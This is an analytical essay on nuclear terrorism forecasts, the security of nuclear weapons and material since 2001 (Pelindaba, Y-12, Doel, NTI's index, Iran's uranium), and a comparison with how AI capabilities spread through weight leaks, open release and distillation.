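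Forecasters also overestimated other kinds of terrorism. Allison recalls that after September 2001, a person could have got odds of 1,000 to 1 by betting that no attack in the United States would kill more than 100 people in the next 16 years. He suspects that most terrorists lacked the organisational skill for very large attacks, and doubts that analysts understand the subject well. These overestimates make it more likely that the nuclear forecasts were too high from the start, and that prevention explains only part of the difference between the forecasts and what happened.

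### Estimates that nobody can check

Downes and Hobbs, of King's College London, doubt that any such forecast means much. They report a gap of nine orders of magnitude between forecasts, but they compare Mueller's one in three billion with Allison's "more likely than not" as if both were annual. Allison's figure was for ten years and is equivalent to about 7 percent a year, which still leaves a gap of about eight orders of magnitude. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn assumed, the expected loss is about $280 billion a year at Allison's odds and about $1,300 a year at Mueller's.

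Downes and Hobbs take the term "virtual risk" from John Adams, a writer on risk. Adams distinguishes dangers that people perceive directly, such as a hot stove, from those they can see only with scientific data, such as cholera in drinking water. He calls a danger "virtual" when there is too little relevant information to assess it either way. Downes and Hobbs give a hostile alien invasion as an example. They think the known thefts and failed purchases are too remote from a successful attack for an analyst to judge from them whether 20 percent or 0.2 percent is a sensible input.

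Downes and Hobbs also object that event trees, the branching diagrams behind calculations such as Bunn's and Mueller's, leave out how terrorists adapt to new defences. For example, after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-takings and assassination attempts rose, and the overall effect was roughly neutral.

Bunn's model also requires an analyst to supply the probability that a group will choose the black market. But that choice depends on what the group expects at every later stage, so a good model would calculate the probability. Downes and Hobbs take this point from the US National Research Council, which made the same criticism of the government's bioterrorism model in 2008. They add that one set of inputs can hardly describe both Aum Shinrikyo, a cult based in a rich country with a functioning police force, and al Qaeda, which at times had a government's protection.

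They would still use models, preferably with a panel of experts, to find where people disagree. If two experts agree about the quality of guards but their estimates of the number of willing groups differ tenfold, another study of guards will not bring them closer. Downes and Hobbs want analysts to study parts of the problem separately, for example by using research on other illegal markets to judge the black-market route. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, likewise asks whether studying the risk can produce useful insights for policy even if nobody determines its true size.

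Their scepticism about numbers is justified for the low estimates but goes too far for the high ones. Two decades without an attack count noticeably against the 51 percent estimate, so it could be tested. But the 1 percent forecast and Mueller's both made two such decades almost certain, so the record cannot be used to choose between them. Even a full century without an attack would have a 90 percent chance under the 1 percent forecast. More years without an attack can therefore lower the highest estimates, but most of the eight orders of magnitude would remain in dispute.

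Allison admits that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy, but argues that the case for action is the same whether the probability of an attack is 15 percent or 51, because an attack would be devastating and prevention is cheap. This is a good argument for removing uranium from a neglected research reactor, which could be worthwhile even at 1 percent, but a poor one for expensive or violent measures. James W. Moore, of Canada's defence department, accepted in a review of Allison's book that the threat was significant, but warned that exaggerating it encouraged preventive war and warrantless wiretapping instead of the duller work of securing nuclear material. Mueller gives the example of the invasion of Iraq, which led to a war fought largely over this fear, in which more than 100,000 people died.

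### Recent official judgements

Recent official warnings are harder to score than Allison's, which always specified a period. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists the period in which an event might happen as one of the basic questions of risk analysis. In a 2024 report on nuclear terrorism, written at the request of Congress, the Academies credited earlier prevention for some of the success so far, but warned that this success is no guarantee and may lead people to think the threat has gone and to move money and attention elsewhere. That would be a serious mistake if prevention is the main reason there has been no attack, but a smaller one if few groups were ever capable of an attack.

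Medico's warning of May 2026 is weak evidence that a non-state group is now more likely to obtain a nuclear weapon. He told reporters that he thought the threat was higher than ever, because terrorists were making more use of new technology and recruiting specialists, including AI experts. But the danger he described was a drone carrying a dirty bomb, which requires no weapons-usable material. The UN account that Kazinform summarises also uses "nuclear terrorism" for attacks on power stations, and still calls the threat unlikely.

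Medico said existing safeguards and international cooperation were part of the reason there had been no attacks. At a meeting during that month's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he and other speakers urged governments to join the 2005 convention that requires its members to make nuclear terrorism a crime. About 66 countries had not joined after 21 years. He thought the main reason was that they lacked the technical capacity to implement it.

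## Since 2001: how well weapons and material are guarded

Governments did a great deal to prevent nuclear terrorism, though nobody can measure how much this contributed to the two decades without an attack. Fences and alarms protect material only as long as somebody maintains them, so the most dependable measure was to remove the material. An institute that has given up its highly enriched uranium (HEU) can't lose any, even if it later stops paying its guards.

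### Removing the material

Much of the HEU outside the nuclear-armed states was fuel for research reactors, small reactors used for experiments and making medical isotopes. The United States and the Soviet Union had exported many of these reactors, often to institutes with little money for security. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) told a US Senate committee that about 130 research reactors still used HEU. He ranked them with the former Soviet Union and Pakistan as the most likely sources of stolen material because their stocks, although modest, were among the most weakly guarded in the world.

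To empty such a site, engineers usually convert the reactor to fuel with less than 20 percent U-235, and the HEU then goes back to the country that supplied it. The new fuel has to contain more uranium to make up for the lower enrichment. Money and politics can cause as much delay as engineering. In August 2002 a joint operation flew 48 kilograms of HEU from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia. The Yugoslav side also wanted help with the institute's decaying spent fuel, but the American government had no authority to pay for that, so NTI, a private organisation, contributed $5 million.

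NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) counts the countries that have at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material. The count fell from 32 in 2012 to 25 in 2014 as Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam gave up all or most of their material. It fell to 24 in 2016 after Uzbekistan did the same, and to 22 in 2018 after Argentina and Poland did. Ghana and Nigeria also sent back the HEU cores of small reactors in 2017 and 2018, but neither had enough material to be counted.

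These countries together held far less than 1 percent of the world's stock. If the worst-guarded sites account for most of the danger, as Bunn argues, the removals reduced the danger by a larger share than they reduced the stock. Taking HEU out of Ukraine before the war there probably mattered more than taking it out of Sweden.

The number of countries with weapons-usable material has stayed at 22 since 2018, and the remaining cases are harder. Nine of the 22 have nuclear weapons. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium (HEU), but suspended the deal the next year after the United States imposed sanctions. South Africa has refused American offers to take its material. A National Academies study in 2016 counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used HEU. More than a third of them were in Russia, which had shown little interest in converting its reactors to other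 fuel.

### The summits of 2010 to 2016

In April 2009 President Obama set the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited other leaders to a summit in Washington in 2010, and more followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. About fifty countries attended each.

The summits worked by giving officials a deadline. They had no power to make rules, but leaders who came were expected to announce something and to report at the next meeting on what they had done. Ukraine promised at the first summit to give up its HEU, and the last of it left the country days before the second. At The Hague, 35 countries promised to write the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join them, although China and India did later.

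The summits also revived a stalled treaty amendment. In 2005 the members of the 1980 convention on physical protection had agreed to extend it to material in domestic use, storage and transport, but two thirds of them had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, which it did in May 2016. The amended convention still excludes military material, which is most of the world's stock, so it might not cover a factory making naval fuel, like the one at Apollo. According to NTI (2026), 47 countries have yet to ratify the amendment.

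Progress slowed after the nuclear security summits ended. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reported substantial improvement from 2012 to 2018 and much slower improvement in the next two years. The timing suggests that the summits mattered, but governments had also dealt with the easiest cases by then. NTI was already warning of a slowdown before the last summit. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, did not attend that summit, which weakened a process that relied on the prestige of attending.

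### Pelindaba, Y-12 and Doel

While the number of sites was falling, three incidents at well-known sites showed that their owners had misjudged their own security.

Pelindaba, near Pretoria, stores hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade HEU that South Africa made for its former nuclear arsenal. On the night of 8 November 2007, two groups of armed men attacked the site. Guards drove one group off. The other group, of four men, got through the perimeter without setting off an alarm, reached the emergency control centre and shot a worker in the chest. The worker raised the first alarm. Bunn told the senators that the four men spent 45 minutes inside without meeting any guards and left the way they had come. The police arrested three suspects but soon released them without charge.

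Nobody knows whether the attackers wanted the HEU. South African officials described the attack as a burglary, and the men went to a control room rather than the HEU store. But burglars do not usually know how to enter a nuclear site undetected, so Bunn's suspicion that an insider may have helped is reasonable. The South African government never released the important details of its investigation, and it had previously turned down American help with security at the site. Other countries would suffer from a theft at Pelindaba, but they had no right to inspect its defences before the attack or to learn afterwards what had gone wrong.

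The United States, which had been offering South Africa this help, had a security breach of its own less than five years later. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and holds the main American reserve of HEU. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, cut through its fences and walked up to the new building that stores the uranium. They hung banners, painted slogans and hammered on the wall until a guard came.

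The Energy Department's inspector general found that alarms had gone off, but guards had grown used to false ones. Some cameras had been out of order for months. A guard who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. One company ran the site and was responsible for the cameras, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials knew about the backlog of repairs but believed they were supposed to leave such matters to the contractors. A few weeks later, inspectors discovered that the guard company had obtained the questions for a security test in advance.

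The activists never got into the building, and thieves would have had a much harder task. Still, Y-12 was among the most expensively protected sites in the world, and a shortage of money or experience cannot explain its failures, as it might explain those at Pelindaba. Sagan's theory of organisations predicts failures of this kind. Each unit did roughly what its contract required, but nobody was responsible for whether the whole system worked.

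In August 2014, somebody deliberately damaged a steam turbine at Doel, a Belgian nuclear power plant, forcing one of its reactors to shut down. NTI (2026) puts the damage at about €30 million. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. While looking into the sabotage, the authorities also learned that Ilyass Boughalab, who had gone to fight in Syria, had worked at the plant.

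The failed investigation suggests that Doel controlled access poorly. If the plant had required people to work in pairs in that area and had recorded who was there, the police would have had fewer suspects. NTI thinks the failure suggests that Doel lacked a good system for reporting suspicious behaviour. That may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker, because a careful saboteur might have given colleagues nothing to report. The sabotage was not a step towards a nuclear weapon, but insiders have also taken part in nearly every known theft of nuclear material, and a site that cannot identify a saboteur would probably have trouble identifying a thief.

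### How NTI scores countries

Since 2012, NTI has tried to compare nuclear security between countries in its Nuclear Security Index, and it published the sixth update in September 2026. The first ranking covers theft in the 22 countries with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material. The second covers the rest of the world, whose territory thieves or smugglers might use. The third ranks 48 countries and areas on how well they protect nuclear facilities against sabotage.

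For the theft ranking, NTI looks at five categories:

- the quantity of material, the number of sites and the frequency of transport
- security measures, such as physical protection, accounting and checks on staff
- treaties and voluntary international commitments
- national laws and the regulator
- the surrounding risks, including corruption, armed conflict and political instability

Each category gets a score C from 0 to 100. NTI multiplies it by a weight w, chosen with the advice of a panel of experts, and adds the results:

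Score = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ + w₅C₅

The category weights add up to 1. If each weight were 0.2, a 50-point drop in one category would lower a country's overall score by 10 points, with all else unchanged. A score of 100 would mean the country met every criterion in the index, not that its security was perfect. NTI rescores earlier years when it revises the criteria, so changes in scores between editions do not simply reflect new criteria.

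The 2023 theft ranking was based on 74 questions. NTI asks yes-or-no questions where it can, such as whether a country's rules require sites to protect against cyberattack, but most of the questions have three or more possible scores. Yes-or-no questions make the scoring easier to repeat, since two researchers reading the same regulation should give the same answer.

In 2023 the median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, and NTI found that the surrounding risks had worsened in 12 of them. In 2026 the largest declines were in the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, according to NTI. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that the American score fell from 76 to 66 and the Russian score from 54 to 47. The American decline was the largest for any country between editions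 of the index. Ten years earlier, NTI's *As Final Head-of-State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches* had listed both countries among the most improved nuclear-armed states.

The rules on staff are weak in many places. NTI found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious behaviour. Only 12 require an annual cybersecurity assessment. Thirty-three hold joint exercises for a site's guards and the police or soldiers who would come to help, but only 21 do so every year. NTI also names 12 countries that have kept improving and have helped others to do so.

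### What a score of rules cannot show

NTI does not inspect sites, and no government would let it, so its index can record whether a country's rules require surveillance but not whether the cameras work. NTI says it assumes that a country with good laws is more likely to have good security at each plant, which is probably true on average. But the cameras at Y-12 were broken even though the United States had detailed rules for the site, and the break-in there happened six months after the first edition of the index came out.

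Guards and police may also train together where no rule requires it. France is among the countries where NTI found no requirement for joint exercises, but this does not show that French guards and police never hold them.

Secrecy affects the results most for the countries that hold weapons. NTI invites governments to correct its preliminary answers. In 2023, ten of the 22 countries with material replied officially, and Britain was the only nuclear-armed state among them. Israel and North Korea publish no nuclear security regulations. For such countries NTI either gives a zero or uses a substitute, such as the sophistication of the armed forces where soldiers guard the material. Military sophistication is weak evidence of whether people with access to the material are stealing it.

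North Korea's score of 25 is the lowest of the 22, partly because of this secrecy. But Bunn considered theft from North Korea very unlikely, because the state kept a small stock under tight control. Both can be right if North Korea publishes few rules but closely watches the people around its material. NTI argues that secretive countries deserve low marks because others have no reason to trust them. That is reasonable in diplomacy, but marking countries down for secrecy makes the score a poorer measure of the chance of theft.

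A country's score is also an average, but a thief needs only one weak site. Suppose one country guards all ten of its sites adequately, while another guards nine very well and neglects the tenth. If both have the same laws, they could get the same score, but the second would be easier to steal from.

The index also can't be used to test whether proliferation makes theft more likely, because its scoring already assumes that it does. A country loses points for having more material, more sites and more transports. Russia's score fell partly because it has made about 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, according to SBS. Bunn's reasoning implies that if this material went into existing vaults with the same guards, storing it raised the chance of theft much less than producing and transporting it did.

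NTI attributes the American decline mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, gave some of the agency's authority to the Energy Department and required the White House to review the agency's draft rules. In spring 2026 the agency voted to phase out the mock attacks it has run at power reactors since 1991, according to The Financial Express' *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the accompanying cut in security inspections is about half.

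The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the decision, points out that these exercises had tested the guards of every operating reactor once every three years. The exercises were meant to prevent sabotage, not the theft of bomb material. The Energy Department oversees the weapons sites that hold most American HEU and plutonium, although the commission regulates two private plants that process HEU. The ten-point fall is therefore good evidence that civilian oversight has weakened, but not that the main American stockpile is easier to steal. Still, Y-12 is a reason to worry about a regulator that relies more heavily on what operators report about themselves.

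### The end of cooperation with Russia

American experts once knew much about security at Russian sites because the United States helped pay for it. Bunn told the senators in 2008 that at many sites the difference since 1994 was "like night and day", and that upgrades at most Russian warhead and material sites were due to be finished that year. He also described problems that equipment could not fix. Some guards were poorly trained or suicidal, and in 2006 President Putin had dismissed a general who helped protect Russia's closed nuclear cities. The state newspaper reported that the general had been handing out passes that let people in and out without being searched.

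In late 2014, after the invasion of Crimea and the sanctions that followed, Russia told the United States that it would stop most of the joint work at Russian sites. In 2016 it suspended an agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme, and in 2025 it withdrew from the agreement. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the two countries had founded in 2006 and had grown to 89 members, stopped meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania set up a forum to replace it, in which NTI counts 63 countries, not including Russia, China or India.

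Russian security has not necessarily returned to the level of 1993. The Russian state pays its guards and has its own reasons to keep bombs away from terrorists. But equipment installed in the 2000s is now old, and no foreign partner knows whether Russia has replaced it. The war has also brought attacks deep into Russian territory and taken soldiers and money that could have guarded sites. The main loss is information. In the 1990s outsiders learned of Russian weaknesses partly because Russian officials invited them in. Now they would probably hear of a new weakness only after something had gone wrong.

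### What the IAEA's database counts

The IAEA counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025 in which somebody lost, stole, or illegally sold or threw away nuclear or other radioactive material. The count covers all radioactive material, not only material that could be used in a bomb.

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
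| Motive unknown | About 1,120 | 24% |
| Probably not connected with either | 3,147 | 68% |

Even the first group includes frauds in which the seller had nothing radioactive, so it is not a list of attempts to get a nuclear weapon. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, a category that also includes natural uranium and ordinary reactor fuel. Most of the rest involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, or contaminated scrap metal.

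Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon were of a few grams. According to the IAEA's summary, the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994, although Potter and Sokova list 1.7 kilograms of uranium, just above the threshold for highly enriched, found in Moscow in 1995. Either way, no find of that size has been publicly reported for about thirty years.

Incidents reported to the IAEA rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. The IAEA attributes the increase to countries reporting older incidents late, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Since 2007 the yearly number has fluctuated around 180 without a clear trend.

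About 400 of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during transport, and in some 240 of those cases nobody has recovered what was taken. Many thieves probably wanted the vehicle or the scrap value of a device and did not know what was inside. These losses matter for dirty bombs, but they are very weak evidence that material for nuclear weapons is being stolen.

The database can also undercount thefts. Countries report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything for 2025. Bunn noted that for almost all the HEU and plutonium police had seized by 2008, the owner had not noticed it was missing before the seizure. A theft that neither the owner nor the police discover is never recorded. The IAEA's totals therefore cannot settle the old dispute over whether large seizures stopped because security improved or because thieves became more skilful.

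### Warheads and material today

The three things people mean by proliferation have continued to move in different directions. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, over 80 percent fewer than the peak of more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But 2,442 of the remaining warheads are retired and waiting for dismantlement, and the number available for use has been rising since 2017.

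| Count | Earlier | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | More than 70,000 (mid-1980s) | 12,187 (2026) |
| Warheads available for use | 9,272 (2017) | 9,745 (2026) |
| Nuclear-armed states | 8 (2001) | 9 (2026) |
| Countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material | 32 (2012) | 22 (2026) |
| HEU | 1,400 to 2,000 tonnes (2007) | About 1,240 tonnes (2024) |
| Separated plutonium | About 500 tonnes (2007) | About 560 tonnes (2024) |

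The latest HEU and plutonium totals are estimates by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The range for 2007 shows how uncertain the HEU figure once was. The HEU total has fallen mainly because Russia and the United States diluted large amounts for use as reactor fuel. Russia alone diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons by 2013 under the scheme that Allison described. The total for separated plutonium has grown because several countries reprocess spent fuel faster than they use the resulting plutonium.

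The total number of warheads fell by only 54 during 2025, according to SIPRI. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), SIPRI attributes the continuing decline entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired weapons, and expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. China, which has about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest. President Macron has ordered an expansion of France's arsenal from 290 warheads, and Britain plans to expand its own from 225.

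The risk of theft from new warheads depends on where they are kept. A Chinese missile in a silo adds little opportunity for theft. France plans a new nuclear air base, which will need its own store, guards and deliveries. Russia and Belarus have both claimed that Russian nuclear weapons are now in Belarus, which had had none since 1996. If they are, a new site in another country probably matters more for nuclear security than several hundred warheads added to existing depots.

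North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Bunn worried that an official there might secretly sell material once the stock was large enough. That possibility has become less remote since 2020, though there is still no public evidence of such an offer.

### Iran's missing uranium

Iran has no nuclear weapon, but it has made a large amount of HEU. When Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. A state would want to enrich this uranium further before using it in a weapon, but it is already far above the threshold for HEU.

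The United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. Inspectors lost access to the places where the uranium had been, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. That November the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer track the material from one inspection to the next. Its director, Rafael Grossi, thought most of the uranium was probably still at the damaged sites. He based this on satellite images and what inspectors had seen before the attacks, because nobody from the agency had weighed or counted the uranium afterwards.

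The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Less than two weeks into the war, the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) predicted that Iran would still have its nuclear expertise, and probably key materials for a bomb, after the war. This was an expert forecast, not an inspection finding, and the 440.9 kilograms is not a current measurement.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran were meant to stop it from getting a bomb, and most of the debate since has been about whether it could still build one. The strikes also created a nuclear security problem. Before them, the uranium was in known places, where inspectors monitored it and the government had strong reasons to guard it. Since then, some of it may have been under rubble and some may have been moved, and Iran itself may not have had an exact account. If a few containers went missing, outsiders might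 not be able to establish that they had been stolen, just as the Atomic Energy Commission could not establish a theft at Apollo.

There is no public evidence that any of Iran's uranium has reached a non-state group. The Iranian authorities still want to keep it, and a group would have to find it, remove it and convert it into a form that a weapon could use. The danger would be greatest if the state lost control of the people who know where the uranium is. Military action against a nuclear programme can make a state's bomb less likely but theft more likely, so an assessment that considers only the first effect will be too favourable to military action.

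### New reactor fuels

In the 1970s, people worried about nuclear theft mainly because they expected the United States to build a plutonium industry, which it then decided not to do. The government is now reconsidering that decision. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium from the weapons programme and to offer it to companies as reactor fuel instead. The department has since invited companies to apply for the plutonium and is reportedly offering about 20 tonnes, or some 2,500 significant quantities.

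The plan would use plutonium that already exists, so it would not add to the world's stock, but it would increase the number of places that handle it. The plutonium is now at a few heavily guarded government sites. As fuel for private reactors, it would pass through factories, along public roads and into the reactors. Burial also requires transport and processing, but only once, and it leaves the plutonium deep underground. Reactor fuel ends up as highly radioactive waste, which also protects the plutonium well, but the material is exposed to theft for longer before then. A company that builds a plutonium factory will also want to keep it supplied after the surplus runs out.

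Other countries have gone further. Russia runs a large reactor entirely on plutonium fuel, and China has been building two reactors that could do the same. NTI considers plants that separate plutonium the biggest cause of growing stocks and calls the risk they create unnecessary. In 2026 it began marking countries down for reprocessing and using plutonium fuel. Supporters reply that plutonium would give countries without uranium a secure supply of fuel and reduce the volume of long-lived waste. A secure supply is worth little while uranium is cheap, as it was when similar plans failed in the past, though it could be worth more if demand for nuclear power grows quickly.

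Many planned reactors would instead use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent U-235. The higher enrichment allows a smaller reactor that runs longer between refuellings. Because HALEU stays below 20 percent, it does not count as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Under the IAEA's guidance, even a very large stock of HALEU belongs in the second of three security categories, while 5 kilograms of U-235 in HEU belongs in the first.

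In a 2024 article in *Science*, Scott Kemp and four other specialists argued that this treatment is out of date. They concluded that uranium near the top of the range could be used in a weapon without further enrichment, and that some of the planned reactors would hold enough of it to make one. They recommended that governments consider a limit of 10 to 12 percent. The reactor industry answers that 20 percent has been the dividing line for decades and that a weapon made from such uranium would be impractically large. A state would have better options, and the bulk and difficulty would be serious obstacles for a group that cannot enrich uranium, but a rule designed with states in mind may still leave the fuel too lightly guarded. The dispute affects many future sites, since companies hope to sell these reactors to countries that have never had a nuclear industry.

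The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, planned at Idaho National Laboratory, would use more than 600 kilograms of weapons-grade highly enriched uranium. In 2023 a group of former officials and scientists objected that the United States had spent decades persuading other countries to give up such fuel, and would find this harder if it used more itself. The laboratory already guards weapons-usable material, so the experiment by itself would add little to the chance of a theft. The objectors worried that an institute elsewhere, with fewer guards, would ask for the same fuel.

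## 2023 to 2026: how the spread of AI capabilities compares

The main objection to plutonium fuel is that it would put weapons-usable material in more hands. Writers on AI make a similar objection to the spread of powerful models. They argue that a few companies can build a model with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen, and that more companies will soon be able to. They add that each new holder creates another chance for a theft or a reckless decision, and that a non-state group needs only one.

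*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare advanced computer chips to fissile material, because AI developers need huge numbers of chips and few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, calls for a nonproliferation policy to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors".

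Critics of the comparison reply that AI has uses throughout the economy while a bomb has only one, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. They also point out that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but conclusions about nuclear weapons apply to AI only where the two are alike in the relevant ways.

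### What corresponds to what

To train a leading model, a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months. This produces a set of numbers, called weights, that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer may run many thousands of copies at once.

| Nuclear weapons | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the match breaks down |
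|---|---|---|
| HEU or separated plutonium | Advanced chips | Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anybody can rent them |
| A warhead | A running copy of a model | The owner can start or stop copies at will |
| A weapon design | Model weights | A design is useless without material, but weights run on commercial hardware |
| A storage site | A data centre or other computer that holds the weights | A thief can copy the weights over a network |
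| A nuclear-armed state | A developer, or anybody else with their own copy of the weights | Most holders are companies, and some publish their weights |

Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to compare with nuclear technology. They resemble weapons-usable material because they are very expensive to produce and nobody can run the model without them, but they can be copied as easily as a weapon design. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on training and can make as many more copies as they like, whereas stolen nuclear material is only enough for a limited number of bombs.

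*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws the same contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and models, which spread easily once their weights are out. The contrast applies only to using a model, because training a leading one still takes infrastructure that few organisations have. Chips are therefore more like enrichment plants than like uranium. Controlling them can limit who makes a powerful model, but does much less to limit who uses one after the weights have spread.

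### How a capability reaches more people

A dangerous AI capability can spread in at least five ways, and some of them have no close nuclear equivalent.

The most familiar way for AI capabilities to spread is theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The Mistral leak came from an insider, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. Insiders were also involved in nearly every known theft of nuclear material. Neither AI model was among the most capable of its time.

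No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is weaker evidence of security than the absence of confirmed warhead thefts, because copying weights leaves the original in place. The auditors at Apollo found a shortage of nuclear material, but a developer must notice the copying itself or learn of it when the thief uses or publishes the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Competitors and states would have good reasons to keep a theft secret.

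Open release has spread far more capability than any known theft. When a developer publishes the weights of a model, anyone can download them, and the model is called open-weight. The closest nuclear equivalent is a government handing over a bomb, but an AI developer doesn't have to fear retaliation as that government would. Publishing weights is generally legal and wins users and goodwill. Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies have done it.

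People can also misuse a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but there the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in hacking, fraud and biology. Anthropic may have missed others. Nobody can monitor the use of an open-weight model on a private computer in this way.

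A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This transfers part of the stronger model's capability without access to its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those are Anthropic's own figures, and it competes with all three companies. Distillation still requires skilled staff and a lot of computing power, so it helps rival companies much more than small violent groups. But those groups also benefit if a company publishes the resulting model.

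The remaining way for a capability to spread is for somebody else to develop it independently. Secrecy delays this less than people might expect. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the leaks from the Manhattan Project, expects rivals to stay close behind an AI project even if its security is as strict as Los Alamos's. Independent development also gets easier every year as training gets cheaper.

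### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain the fall in cost with a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, including for the companies with the largest budgets. A new capability therefore usually appears first at one or two rich developers, then reaches smaller companies, and later individuals. By then, the leading developers have more advanced capabilities.

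According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends applied to a large language model, the cost of matching its performance would halve about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million would cost $1 million to match after about three and a half years, and $10,000 after about seven.

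*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 13 months. These figures are only a rough guide, and developers must also pay for data and skilled engineers. Kembery adds that training may become harder to notice if developers can use smaller models or spread the work over many scattered computers.

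The leaders have also increased their spending. Pilz and colleagues put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. They argue that governments and developers can use the leaders' advantage as a warning period. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can warn others and help prepare defences before the capability spreads.

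This argument has important exceptions. Some dangerous capabilities don't need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, so a small organisation could be the first to develop a dangerous specialised model in biology. The leaders also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because others can then catch up.

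Even a lasting advantage may be of little use for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Similarly, the nuclear states have had much better weapons for decades, but a crude bomb like those of 1945 could still destroy a city centre.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open release makes AI capabilities spread much faster than falling costs alone would. A company with a large budget pays to train a model and then releases it to everyone, so a group that can't afford the training doesn't have to wait seven years for the cost to fall.

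Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many capability tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. Epoch's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

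Developers that follow can also need much less computation to reach a similar level. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

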